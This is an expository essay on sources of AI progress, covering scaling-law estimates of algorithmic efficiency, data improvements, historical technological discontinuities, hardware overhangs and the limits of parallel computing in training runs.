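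Replacing an LSTM with a modern Transformer cut the compute needed by 7.9-fold at this small scale. For improvements they had not tested, Gundlach and colleagues added generous estimates from other research. These were threefold for better data, 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and twofold for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Together, the gains multiply to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

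Their explanation is that the value of some methods grows with compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and fitted a scaling law to each:

- Transformer: L − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)
- LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Both fits use 1.9 for E, the part of the loss that compute cannot remove. If a developer trains a Transformer with ten times more compute, an LSTM needs 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24 times more, to keep matching its loss. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its compute. An early Transformer design had an exponent of 0.089, so nearly all the change in the exponent came from replacing the LSTM rather than from later refinements.

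The other method whose value grew with compute was a better way to divide a compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into a larger model. Under their formula, a developer with ten times more compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on 1.9 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that size and data should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2-fold each for the same increase in compute, and trained a model called Chinchilla this way. Later researchers attributed the older formula's error partly to the small models it was based on. The two formulas give similar results at modest scales, but the older one wastes more compute as budgets grow.

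Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the training compute typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the move from LSTMs to early Transformers, 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla rebalancing and about 2.6-fold from all the other improvements together. These multiply to about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining gap to 22,000 is a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, many small untested improvements or errors in the exponents.

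The result depends on a long extrapolation from small models, since the 2023 budget was more than ten thousand times larger than that of any of the training runs. Small errors in the exponents therefore change the result greatly. If the gap between the two exponents were 25% narrower, the total would be 485-fold instead of 3,360-fold, and if it were 25% wider, the total would be 35,860-fold. The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and have hardly tried with LSTMs. Even so, the two large changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied their assumptions. There is also some independent support for the finding that the advantage of Transformers grows with scale, because Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found in 2021 that they scaled better than LSTMs in speech recognition.

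If the explanation is right, a decade of research has helped people training small models far less than it has helped the leading developers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that methods improved only about 20-fold for models trained with 10^16 FLOP. Hardware improved more than that if its performance doubled every two years, which amounts to a 32-fold gain over a decade.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, with extrapolations to 2025, to estimate how fast algorithms would have improved without growing compute budgets. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, compared with about every 7 months at the scale developers reached. Forethought adds that Gundlach and colleagues may have undercounted the gains from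 algorithms, because they treated mixture of experts as a fixed twofold gain. Two other studies found that this gain grew with compute, and one put it at 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and the other at 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP.

### Better data

Most estimates of algorithmic progress include any improvement that compute does not explain. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a post shared on LessWrong, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that much of this remainder comes from better training text. Developers now filter the text they take from the web and use existing models to write more.

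Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on different combinations of the two with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, since loss on one collection cannot be compared fairly with loss on another. Switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as using 12 times more compute, while switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped only as much as using 3.7 times more.

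Combining the data and recipe improvements was worth about 15 times more compute, well below the 44 times that multiplying their separate gains would give. Patel and Han still describe the improvements as mostly independent, because the sum of a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

They also doubt that data would have such a clear advantage in the largest models. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has less capacity, while heavy filtering leaves too little text to train a large one. Many changes to model design also served purposes that the experiment could not measure, such as keeping a training run stable on thousands of chips. These changes are valuable because they make it possible to use more compute.

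If much of the measured progress does come from data, that progress is weak evidence for either side of the debate about computing power and ideas. Choosing and cleaning text is not an algorithm in the usual sense, and Brooks would probably count it as another way of putting human knowledge into the system. But filtering often uses trained models, and developers could not use so much text without the compute to train on it.

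### Estimates of the current rate

Ho and colleagues' central estimate amounts to about threefold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) collects several newer estimates that are much higher and explains the two methods behind them. One is to track how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability has changed over time. The other is to fit a formula that relates ability, compute and date.

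Two of the newer estimates of algorithmic progress date from December 2025. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues, puts many benchmarks on a single scale of ability. Its main fit gives sixfold a year, and two alternative calculations on the same scale give 10-fold and 20-fold. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimated "catch-up" progress, or how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. His median estimate was 16-fold a year. After taking other considerations into account, he guessed 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

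The last column of this table converts each rate into a share of growth in effective compute, assuming training compute grows 4.1-fold a year.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Share from better methods and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retrained small models with public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 24% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 34% |
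| Ho and colleagues | How well published models predicted text, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 44% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Ability across many benchmarks | 6-fold | 56% |
| MIRI's catch-up estimate | Compute needed to reach an existing level of ability | 16-fold | 66% |

The shares range from a quarter to two-thirds, so these estimates cannot settle whether compute or software has contributed more. Some of the spread is noise. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair would imply fivefold progress every month, or about 240 million-fold a year.

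The estimates also measure different things. A later model can reach an old level of ability with little compute by learning from the outputs of a stronger model, which researchers call distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT. Catch-up rates are therefore a better measure of how soon other developers can match a leading system than of how fast the leaders advance.

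*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly warns that estimates can seem to agree while measuring different things. It compares three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. Two are for the cost of training and the third is for the cost of running a finished model, a decline the post attributes mostly to distillation.

An Epoch AI author guesses that training efficiency is improving about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He is also uneasy about the rate because it implies that DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Better data could explain part of this discrepancy, as could methods that help more as compute grows. He thinks data better explains the most recent gains, because models have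 kept improving over a year in which training compute grew little.

None of the estimates in the table fully covers the training done after a model has learned to predict text, which has produced much of the recent progress. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved as much on some mathematics and science benchmarks as they would have with 10 times more training compute. But reasoning models need more compute for each answer.

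### Why the shares cannot be separated cleanly

Even perfect data would not give a single answer, because the credit depends on the order in which the changes happen. Suppose a developer starts with a small LSTM and ends with a large Transformer. If the developer changes the design first, the switch is worth about eight times the compute, and the rest of the progress is credited to added compute. If the developer enlarges the LSTM first, the same switch is worth more than a thousand times the compute. The Shapley method averages the two answers on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 90-fold, but it is a rule for sharing credit and does not measure what caused the progress.

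The choice of baseline can determine whether algorithms appear to improve at all. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger models that all use the same mixture-of-experts Transformer. The models' efficiency rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. The algorithm never changes, so the apparent 63% annual gain comes entirely from spending more on compute.

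People also design methods for the computers they have or soon expect to have. Christiano's third cause of progress in chess, software adapted to bigger computers, is one example. Language models are another, since the Chinchilla rule was of little use until people trained models with large amounts of compute.

The experiments that find better methods also require compute. Alex Paino, who worked on training OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described how many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale, so developers need large test runs to tell which are worth keeping. Forethought points out that more compute can make a good idea easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would beat a carefully tuned LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it, whereas with the compute budgets of the early 2010s they might have overlooked it.

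A sudden thousandfold increase in computing power could therefore do more than give today's methods a thousand times as much compute. It might also make it worth using some other method that looks worse than a Transformer at present scales. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods could exist. They would look unpromising in small experiments, so researchers would have no reason to pursue them, and nobody can say how many there are or how much compute they would need.

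## Did earlier advances in hardware make AI jump?

Computing has become far more than a thousand times cheaper since the 1950s, and AI researchers have moved to new kinds of machine several times. If hardware can make AI jump, some of those changes should show up as jumps in the record of AI progress.

### Jumps in other technologies

By 2020 AI Impacts had examined 38 technological trends. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly put some measure of technology more than a century ahead of its earlier trend.

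| Event | What jumped | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | about 350 |
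| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

None of the ten jumps was in computing. The closest thing in the collection to a new kind of computing hardware is probably the switch from copper to optical fibre in transatlantic cables, which replaced electrical signals with light. But AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in total transatlantic bandwidth between 1956 and 2018.

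On average, a trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, which would mean very roughly a 3% chance in any 30-year period. AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats its count as a loose upper bound. Nuño Sempere, who studied the *Great Eastern* independently, makes the same point in *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. Someone suggested the ship to him because it was surprising, so it is weak evidence of how common such cases are. But the average also includes many centuries in which technology hardly changed. Most of the jumps came after 1800, although better records may be part of the reason.

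Single features of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps per trend, counting the less certain ones, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. Similarly, a new computer is more likely to bring a jump in the speed of one kind of calculation than in what AI can do.

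Two of the ten events depended on newly discovered physics. Engineers built the first atomic bombs soon after scientists discovered nuclear fission. Physicists thought theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin, until a new class of ceramics superconducted at over 90. These cases are some encouragement to people who expect a jump from quantum computers, which also exploit unusual physics. But Grace counted roughly 70 scientific advances of similar importance in the twentieth century, though probably far fewer of them brought an immediate new ability.

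Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour, only six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds, but it could not cross an ocean. Aeroplanes then gained speed and range for 16 years. When one could fly the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, it crossed about four times faster than the best passenger liner. A new kind of computer could likewise improve for years on small problems, then overtake ordinary chips as soon as it could handle a whole AI workload. But forecasters who followed the new machine's progress could predict this jump, as Grace thinks they could have done with missiles.

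### Chess, image recognition and Go

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates chess programs by playing them against each other on standard computers. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the best program's rating never jumped ten years ahead of its trend between 1984 and 2018. The most noticeable jump was one of four years in 2008. Another AI Impacts page reports a jump of slightly over five years in 2007.

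In 2008 the association moved some programs from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory. At the same time, a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Two other rating lists also jumped around then without a hardware change, so the new program must explain part of the rise. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. New hardware and new software therefore both contributed, but together they brought only a few years' worth of progress. Ratings then kept rising slowly. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* gives a top rating of 3,529 in 2019 and 3,558 in July 2020.

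The list covers only standard computers, so it leaves out Deep Blue. If desktop programs reached Kasparov's level around 2006, as Hippke estimated, Deep Blue was about nine years ahead of them. IBM got that lead by putting 480 custom chips into one very expensive machine, so playing strength per dollar would show a much smaller jump.

The image-labelling contest ImageNet had run only twice before AlexNet won it in 2012. The best programs got 28.2% of the images wrong in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet got 16.4% wrong. At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, its improvement of 9.4 points would have taken 3.9 years. It took one, so AlexNet arrived about three years early. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives the same figure, but also gives four years if the logarithm of the error rate follows a straight line, and six if one divided by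 the error rate does.

These estimates are fragile because they rest on only two earlier results. If the 2011 winner had got 27.0% wrong instead of 25.8%, the raw error rate would give nearly eight years and the reciprocal would give about 14, enough to count as a moderate discontinuity. The change in pace afterwards is easier to see. The winning error rates were 11.7% in 2013, 6.7% in 2014 and 3.6% in 2015, so errors halved about every 16 months after AlexNet. At the pace of 2010 to 2011, halving them would have taken nearly eight years. Grace also found jumps and changes of pace together elsewhere. Of the 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump.

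For Go, AI Impacts wanted someone to measure the recent jump in playing strength after adjusting for hardware. The policy researcher Miles Brundage examined the role of hardware in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, shortly before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. He thought the program might be "a few years ahead of schedule", but that much of its lead came from using more machines. Its smallest version, which ran on 48 ordinary processors and one graphics chip, had an Elo rating of about 2,200, only slightly above the best earlier programs. The largest version, with 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips, was well over 3,000, so hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. *performance trends in ai* (2017) draws the opposite lesson from the AlphaGo team's data, because exponential growth in hardware brought at most a linear rise in Elo. Both readings are fair, since each doubling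 of hardware added only limited strength, but Google could afford many doublings at once.

Brundage added that if the same project had started 10 or 20 years later, hardware might have let the program jump straight from amateur to superhuman strength, which would have been a hardware overhang.

People also disagree about whether AlphaGo was predictable. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was only one year off. But progress slowed after that, and Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have changed his forecast if he had repeated the calculation in 2015. Yudkowsky recalls that expert forecasters gave AlphaGo a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his general objection is that progress that looks gradual afterwards, when people know which measure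 to plot, may not have looked gradual at the time.

### How graphics processors changed neural networks

The strongest case for a jump caused by hardware is the adoption of graphics processors. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a software system that made it much easier to use these chips for work other than video games. In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford used a graphics card to train deep belief networks, an early type of deep neural network. For large networks the card was up to 70 times faster than a dual-core processor. Training a network with 100 million parameters took about a day instead of several weeks.

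At the 1.3-fold yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, a 70-fold gain equals about 16 years of progress. But the measured gain depends on how well programmers use the ordinary processor. In 2010 a team from Intel, which sold such processors, tuned 14 kinds of calculation for both types of chip and found that the graphics card was only 2.5 times faster on average, equal to 3.5 years of progress. Whether the switch was a discontinuity in computing therefore depends on which test better reflects how researchers would have used ordinary processors if they had not had graphics cards.

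Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland came closest to testing new hardware on its own. In 2010 they trained a plain neural network to read a standard set of handwritten digits, using backpropagation, by then an old method. They added distorted copies of the training images and used a graphics card to make the long training practical. The network got 0.35% of the 10,000 test digits wrong. The previous record was about 0.39%, or four more mistakes. By then the test was nearly too easy to show a large gain. In 2011 the group's convolutional networks won a contest for recognising traffic signs, with 99.46% correct compared with 98.84% for people.

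In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained AlexNet on two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards in five to six days. The cards had been on sale since 2010 for about $500 each. Together they had a theoretical speed of about 3.2 trillion operations a second. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer of 2000, had a theoretical speed of 12.3 trillion and cost about $110 million. At that speed it could have trained AlexNet in less than two days, though real programs never reach theoretical speeds. The necessary computing power had existed for more than a decade, but few researchers would have got time on such a machine for a method that most of the field considered unpromising. Graphics cards made the experiment cheap enough for a small university group to try.

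Most of this speed-up came from using an existing type of chip for a new purpose, and only a little came from newer chips. The GTX 580 was about 1.7 times faster than the leading Nvidia card of 2008 and had up to three times the memory. The extra memory mattered because AlexNet's intermediate results and 60 million parameters did not fit on one card.

AlexNet also needed far more data than earlier researchers had. It trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, the collection behind the contest, which Fei-Fei Li's group had released in 2009. Caltech-101, a popular earlier collection, had about 9,000 images, and a network as large as AlexNet could have memorised them. The three researchers also used newer techniques. A simpler activation function made a small test network learn about six times faster. Dropout randomly switched off parts of the network during training to prevent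 memorisation, but roughly doubled the training time.

The evidence therefore doesn't justify attributing AlexNet's three to six years to hardware. Training on the same cards with only 9,000 images would probably have achieved little. So would training with the 1.2 million images on one ordinary processor, which could have taken months. Krizhevsky and his colleagues thought faster graphics chips and bigger datasets would be enough to improve their results.

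Developers scaled up AI experiments faster than hardware got cheaper. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, reports an OpenAI estimate that the compute used in the largest AI experiment grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.5 months. According to *on ai and compute*, he also found that compute per dollar grew 4 to 12 times more slowly. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper hardware therefore accounted for between a twelfth and a quarter of the growth, and the rest came from companies spending more. They had learned from using graphics chips that the extra spending was worthwhile.

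### The AI computers of the 1980s and 1990s

Governments and companies tried several times to improve AI by building special computers. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort that cost about $400 million. Its goal was to build computers that could translate languages, understand speech and answer questions by reasoning from stored facts. The hardware was meant to run logic programs on many processors at once, at 100 million to a billion logical steps a second, compared with perhaps 100,000 on ordinary machines of the time.

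The project built working parallel machines, some with hundreds of processors, and roughly reached the lower end of its speed target, but it did not produce the promised abilities. Even a machine that reasons a thousand times faster needs people to supply its facts and rules, and nobody knew how to write down enough of them for a machine to understand ordinary speech. Japanese computer companies also showed little interest in the machines, because conventional computers had improved quickly and ran the software that customers already owned.

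Lisp machines were built for a more modest purpose, which was to run the programming language Lisp quickly. Many AI programmers in the United States used Lisp, but it ran slowly on ordinary computers. Symbolics and other companies sold workstations with special circuits for it, often for $50,000 to $100,000 each, and customers used them to build expert systems. The machines were pleasant to program and worked as their makers claimed. But by the late 1980s, cheaper general-purpose workstations ran Lisp about as well, and the market for Lisp machines collapsed. The faster machines also didn't fix the main weakness of expert systems, which was that people had to write and maintain thousands of rules.

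These machines were short-lived because ordinary computers were improving so fast. At the doubling times of 12 to 18 months that Moravec reported for the 1980s and 1990s, a machine with a tenfold advantage would lose it within three to five years. To stay ahead, a small company had to design a new generation of chips in that time with the money from a few thousand sales.

The Connection Machine is a closer precedent for today's hopes for massively parallel computing. Danny Hillis designed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and founded Thinking Machines to build it. The first model, from the mid-1980s, had 65,536 very simple processors. Hillis wanted to give each concept in a network of knowledge its own processor, so that the machine could search the whole network at once. Customers mostly bought later models for scientific work such as simulating fluids, and the company went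 bankrupt in 1994.

In 1987 Guy Blelloch and Charles Rosenberg used the Connection Machine to train NETtalk, a neural network that learned to pronounce English text, several hundred times faster than on a VAX, a common minicomputer. That speed-up was larger than the one Raina, Madhavan and Ng reported 22 years later, but no leap in AI followed. The Connection Machine cost millions of dollars, so few people could use one. The available networks were also small, and they had little to learn from because large labelled collections like ImageNet did not exist.

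By the early 1990s, several companies were making chips specifically for neural networks. Intel's ETANN stored about 10,000 connection strengths as electrical charges and performed around two billion multiplications a second, but it was too imprecise for most training. Bell Labs built a partly analog chip called ANNA and in 1992 used it to run a network that recognised 1,000 handwritten characters a second. This was much faster than simulating the same network on an ordinary computer, but the error rate was about the same. Running networks faster would have improved AI only if someone had a use for much larger ones, and ordinary processors were soon quick enough for the networks people had.

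These machines failed for different reasons, and their makers sometimes chose the wrong method. Graphics chips had an advantage over all these machines because video game players paid for each new generation of chips, whether or not neural networks worked.

### The search for overhangs

The adoption of graphics chips resembles a hardware overhang, since the chips existed before researchers had the method and dataset to use them well. In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar cases outside AI. He was interested in the fear that if governments banned AI progress for, say, five years while chips kept improving, developers might use the better hardware to catch up very quickly as soon as the ban ended.

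Heninger searched several hundred graphs, from AI Impacts' case studies and a database of 135 technologies, for cases where an external event such as a war or a law interrupted a clear trend, and better inputs then allowed rapid growth until the technology was back on that trend. His answer to the question in the title was no.

Land speed records came closest. The Second World War stopped attempts on the record in 1939, and it rose little until 1963. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, and speeds rose extremely fast for two years. They then stopped rising again without quite reaching the old trend line. Few people were trying to break the record, and Heninger thinks someone would have put a jet engine in a car sooner if the contest had mattered more.

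Heninger suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom repeal a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers move elsewhere while it lasts. A ban may also reduce demand for the technology's inputs, so they improve more slowly. Jet engines kept improving without demand from extremely fast cars, which made up almost none of their market. But AI accounts for much of the demand for graphics chips and all of the demand for Google's TPUs, so a ban on AI would probably slow improvements in those chips too. This was much less true before 2012, when demand for graphics chips came from gaming and neural networks were a tiny part of the market.

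One reasonable objection is that AI differs from most technologies because its main input has become cheaper for decades and would probably continue to do so during a ban. Steel and concrete have not become a thousand times cheaper, so a pause in bridge building would not leave engineers with a comparable surplus. But falling prices alone would have a fairly small effect. If computing per dollar grows 1.3-fold a year, computing becomes 3.7 times cheaper in five years, which is less than one year of the recent 4.1-fold growth in training compute. A much larger jump would require investors to return at once with the budgets they would have had without the ban, and Heninger doubts that they would.

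His search also leaves out pauses with technical causes, such as a missing idea, because they reveal little about the effects of a law. Overhangs from such pauses matter most for new computers, though, and he did find cases of rapid growth after them. Progress in optical fibre stalled between its third and fourth generations, because the next design needed three changes to work together, and then quickly caught up with its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also progressed in bursts as new designs replaced exhausted ones. A missing method could hold AI back in the same way while hardware improved. However, even these bursts were modest by the standard of AI Impacts, which counted no jump of more than ten years in either technology.

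### The record since 2024

AI has recently improved faster without any new kind of computer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, so the faster pace has continued but has not clearly increased again.

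Progress sped up, but there was no sudden jump at the start. After nearly two and a half years at the faster pace, the index is about two years ahead of where the old trend would have put it. Epoch notes that the change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning at the leading companies. The timing fits only loosely, since OpenAI released o1 five months after the estimated turning point, and it doesn't prove that either development caused the change. Both are changes in how people train and run models, though they also use a lot of compute, so they would have been less useful on the hardware of ten years earlier.

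Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose much more suddenly, from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in early September, all on conventional chips. As with AlexNet, there are too few earlier results to say how many years of progress this represents. A new benchmark can also exaggerate a jump. Its designers choose tasks that existing models fail, so a moderate improvement may be enough to solve many of them at once.

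The software around a model can change the score as much as a new model does. Astra scored 62.7% and, on the same day, 99.9% with OpenAI's own context software. That 37-point difference is larger than the improvement from March to July. If OpenAI had moved Astra to a new kind of chip that week, observers could easily have credited the chip with a gain that came from the software.

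## What more parallel computing can and cannot speed up

The Connection Machine and graphics chips both sped up neural networks by doing many calculations at once, and developers now train their largest models on many thousands of chips. Adding processors is often easier than making each one faster, but it only helps with work that programmers can divide. Some AI work is serial, meaning that each step cannot begin until earlier ones have finished.

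### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that the indivisible part of a job limits how much faster a parallel machine can do it. Suppose one processor would spend a fraction p of its time on work that N processors could share evenly. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If 95% of a job can be split among processors (p = 0.95), ten processors finish it 6.9 times faster than one, 100 processors 16.8 times faster and 1,000 processors 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the other 5% of the work takes as long as before.

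According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), Amdahl estimated that about 40% of the instructions that real programs ran were serial, mostly housekeeping for data. He thought programmers might halve that share but would probably never cut it by a factor of three, so he put the greatest possible speed-up at five to seven times.

In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), Gustafson reported that he and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories had achieved speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on three physics simulations using 1,024 processors. Serial work made up 0.4–0.8% of these programs, so Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of only about 110 to 200.

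The difference arose because the group had made the simulations bigger. People with a larger machine usually take on a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and let it run for about as long as before. The divisible work then grows with the number of processors, while serial work such as loading the program hardly grows. If a machine with N processors spends a fraction p′ of its time on divisible work, a single processor would take (1 − p′) + p′N times as long to do the same job. With 1,000 processors and p′ = 0.95, the speed-up is about 950.

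Shi (1996) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* that the two laws are identical. In the last example, a single processor would spend 99.995% of its time on the divisible work, and using that fraction as p in Amdahl's formula also gives 950. Gustafson argued that p rises as the problem grows. Amdahl's version is more useful to someone who wants the same result sooner, and Gustafson's to someone who wants a bigger result in the same time.

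Neural-network training fits Gustafson's law well. Developers who get more chips usually train a larger model on more text, rather than training the same model faster. Nearly all the extra work is matrix multiplication, which many chips can share.

But a computer that can do more work can't necessarily handle a proportionally larger problem, as *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) pointed out. If the work grows with the cube of a problem's size, 1,000 times more processors can handle a problem only ten times larger in the same time. Similarly, under the Chinchilla rule, 1,000 times more compute is enough to train a language model only about 32 times larger, on about 32 times more text.

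### Why parallel machines cannot outrun exponential growth

When the work grows exponentially, as it does in searching a game tree, adding processors helps as little as making them faster. If each extra item doubles the number of possibilities, 1,000 times as many processors can handle only about ten more items.

In 1994 Leonard Adleman, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, tried an extreme form of parallel computing with DNA. He wanted to find a route that visited each of seven points exactly once, following the one-way roads between them. He gave each point a random sequence of 20 DNA letters. For a typical road, he made strands that combined the last ten letters of its starting point with the first ten letters of its end point. He mixed about 30 trillion copies of each road's strand with short matching pieces that held neighbouring roads together. The strands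 joined into molecules that each represented a random route.

Adleman then filtered out the wrong routes. He kept the molecules that began and ended at the right points, then those of the right length for seven points, and then checked for the remaining points one at a time, which left molecules for the correct route. By his estimate, the joining reaction carried out roughly 10^14 operations, which would have taken the fastest supercomputer then available about 100 seconds. The whole experiment took seven days of laboratory work, though a person can solve the same puzzle by eye.

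In 1995 another computer scientist, Juris Hartmanis, calculated that for 200 points the same method would need a mass of DNA greater than that of the Earth. It needs at least one molecule for every possible route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of points. Faster chemistry would not help, because it would not reduce the number of molecules needed. A better algorithm can help, as it did with the Pythagorean triples problem. Hartmanis's objection does not apply to quantum computers, because they do not need a separate piece of matter for each possibility.

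### Splitting up a training run

Training a neural network means repeating one step many times. The chips process a batch of examples, work out how to change each parameter to reduce the error on that batch, and make the changes. Programmers have three main ways to divide the work within a step:

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a copy of the model and a share of the batch, and the groups then combine the changes they have worked out.
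- **Tensor parallelism** splits the large tables of numbers inside a layer, so that several chips share one multiplication.
- **Pipeline parallelism** puts different layers on different chips, which pass their results along like workers on an assembly line.

All three require chips to exchange data, and a pipeline can also leave chips waiting for work. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives the idle share of a simple pipeline as (P − 1) / (P − 1 + m), where P is the number of stages and m is the number of pieces the batch is cut into. With eight stages, the chips are idle 47% of the time if the batch is cut into eight pieces and 11% if it is cut into 56, but smaller pieces can make the chips less efficient. A newer schedule removes the waiting by postponing some calculations until a chip would otherwise be idle.

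Training steps have to happen in order, because each one starts from the parameters that the last one produced. Larger batches can reduce the number of steps, because averaging over more examples gives a more accurate estimate of the best change to the parameters. Once the estimate is accurate, further examples add little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, described this trade-off with the formula

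(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps needed to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples processed in those steps. S_min is the fewest steps needed, however large the batch, and E_min is the fewest examples needed. The critical batch size is E_min/S_min. A run with that batch size needs twice the minimum number of both steps and examples.

Suppose S_min is 10,000 steps and E_min is 10 billion tokens, so that the critical batch size is one million tokens.

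| Batch size (tokens) | Steps | Tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 110,000 | 11 billion |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 20 billion |
| 10 million | 11,000 | 110 billion |

Going from the first row to the second cuts the number of steps by a factor of 5.5 and uses 1.8 times as much compute. Another tenfold increase in the batch size cuts the steps by a factor of only 1.8 and uses 5.5 times as much compute. Beyond the critical batch size, extra processors mostly do redundant work.

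McCandlish and colleagues found that the largest useful batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for labelling ImageNet pictures to millions for playing Dota 2. It also rose during training, because a better model makes subtler errors, which take more examples to detect. Their theory predicts the largest useful batch only to within about a factor of ten and depends on simplifications they called unfounded. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) offers a way to measure it with a little extra training, without the theory's strongest assumptions.

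### How large a training run can get

Chips also need time to move data. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiplications in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory. To keep it busy, programmers have to give it large blocks of work, such as multiplying two tables with about 900 rows and columns each. Spreading a model over more chips makes each chip's block smaller, until the chip spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

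Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that, with 2024 technology, this would start to make chips less efficient in a three-month training run at about 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the largest run up to then. They thought developers would reach that size in about three years. More chips would still help beyond that point, but less than before. In one case they describe, eight times as many chips would do only four times as much useful work.

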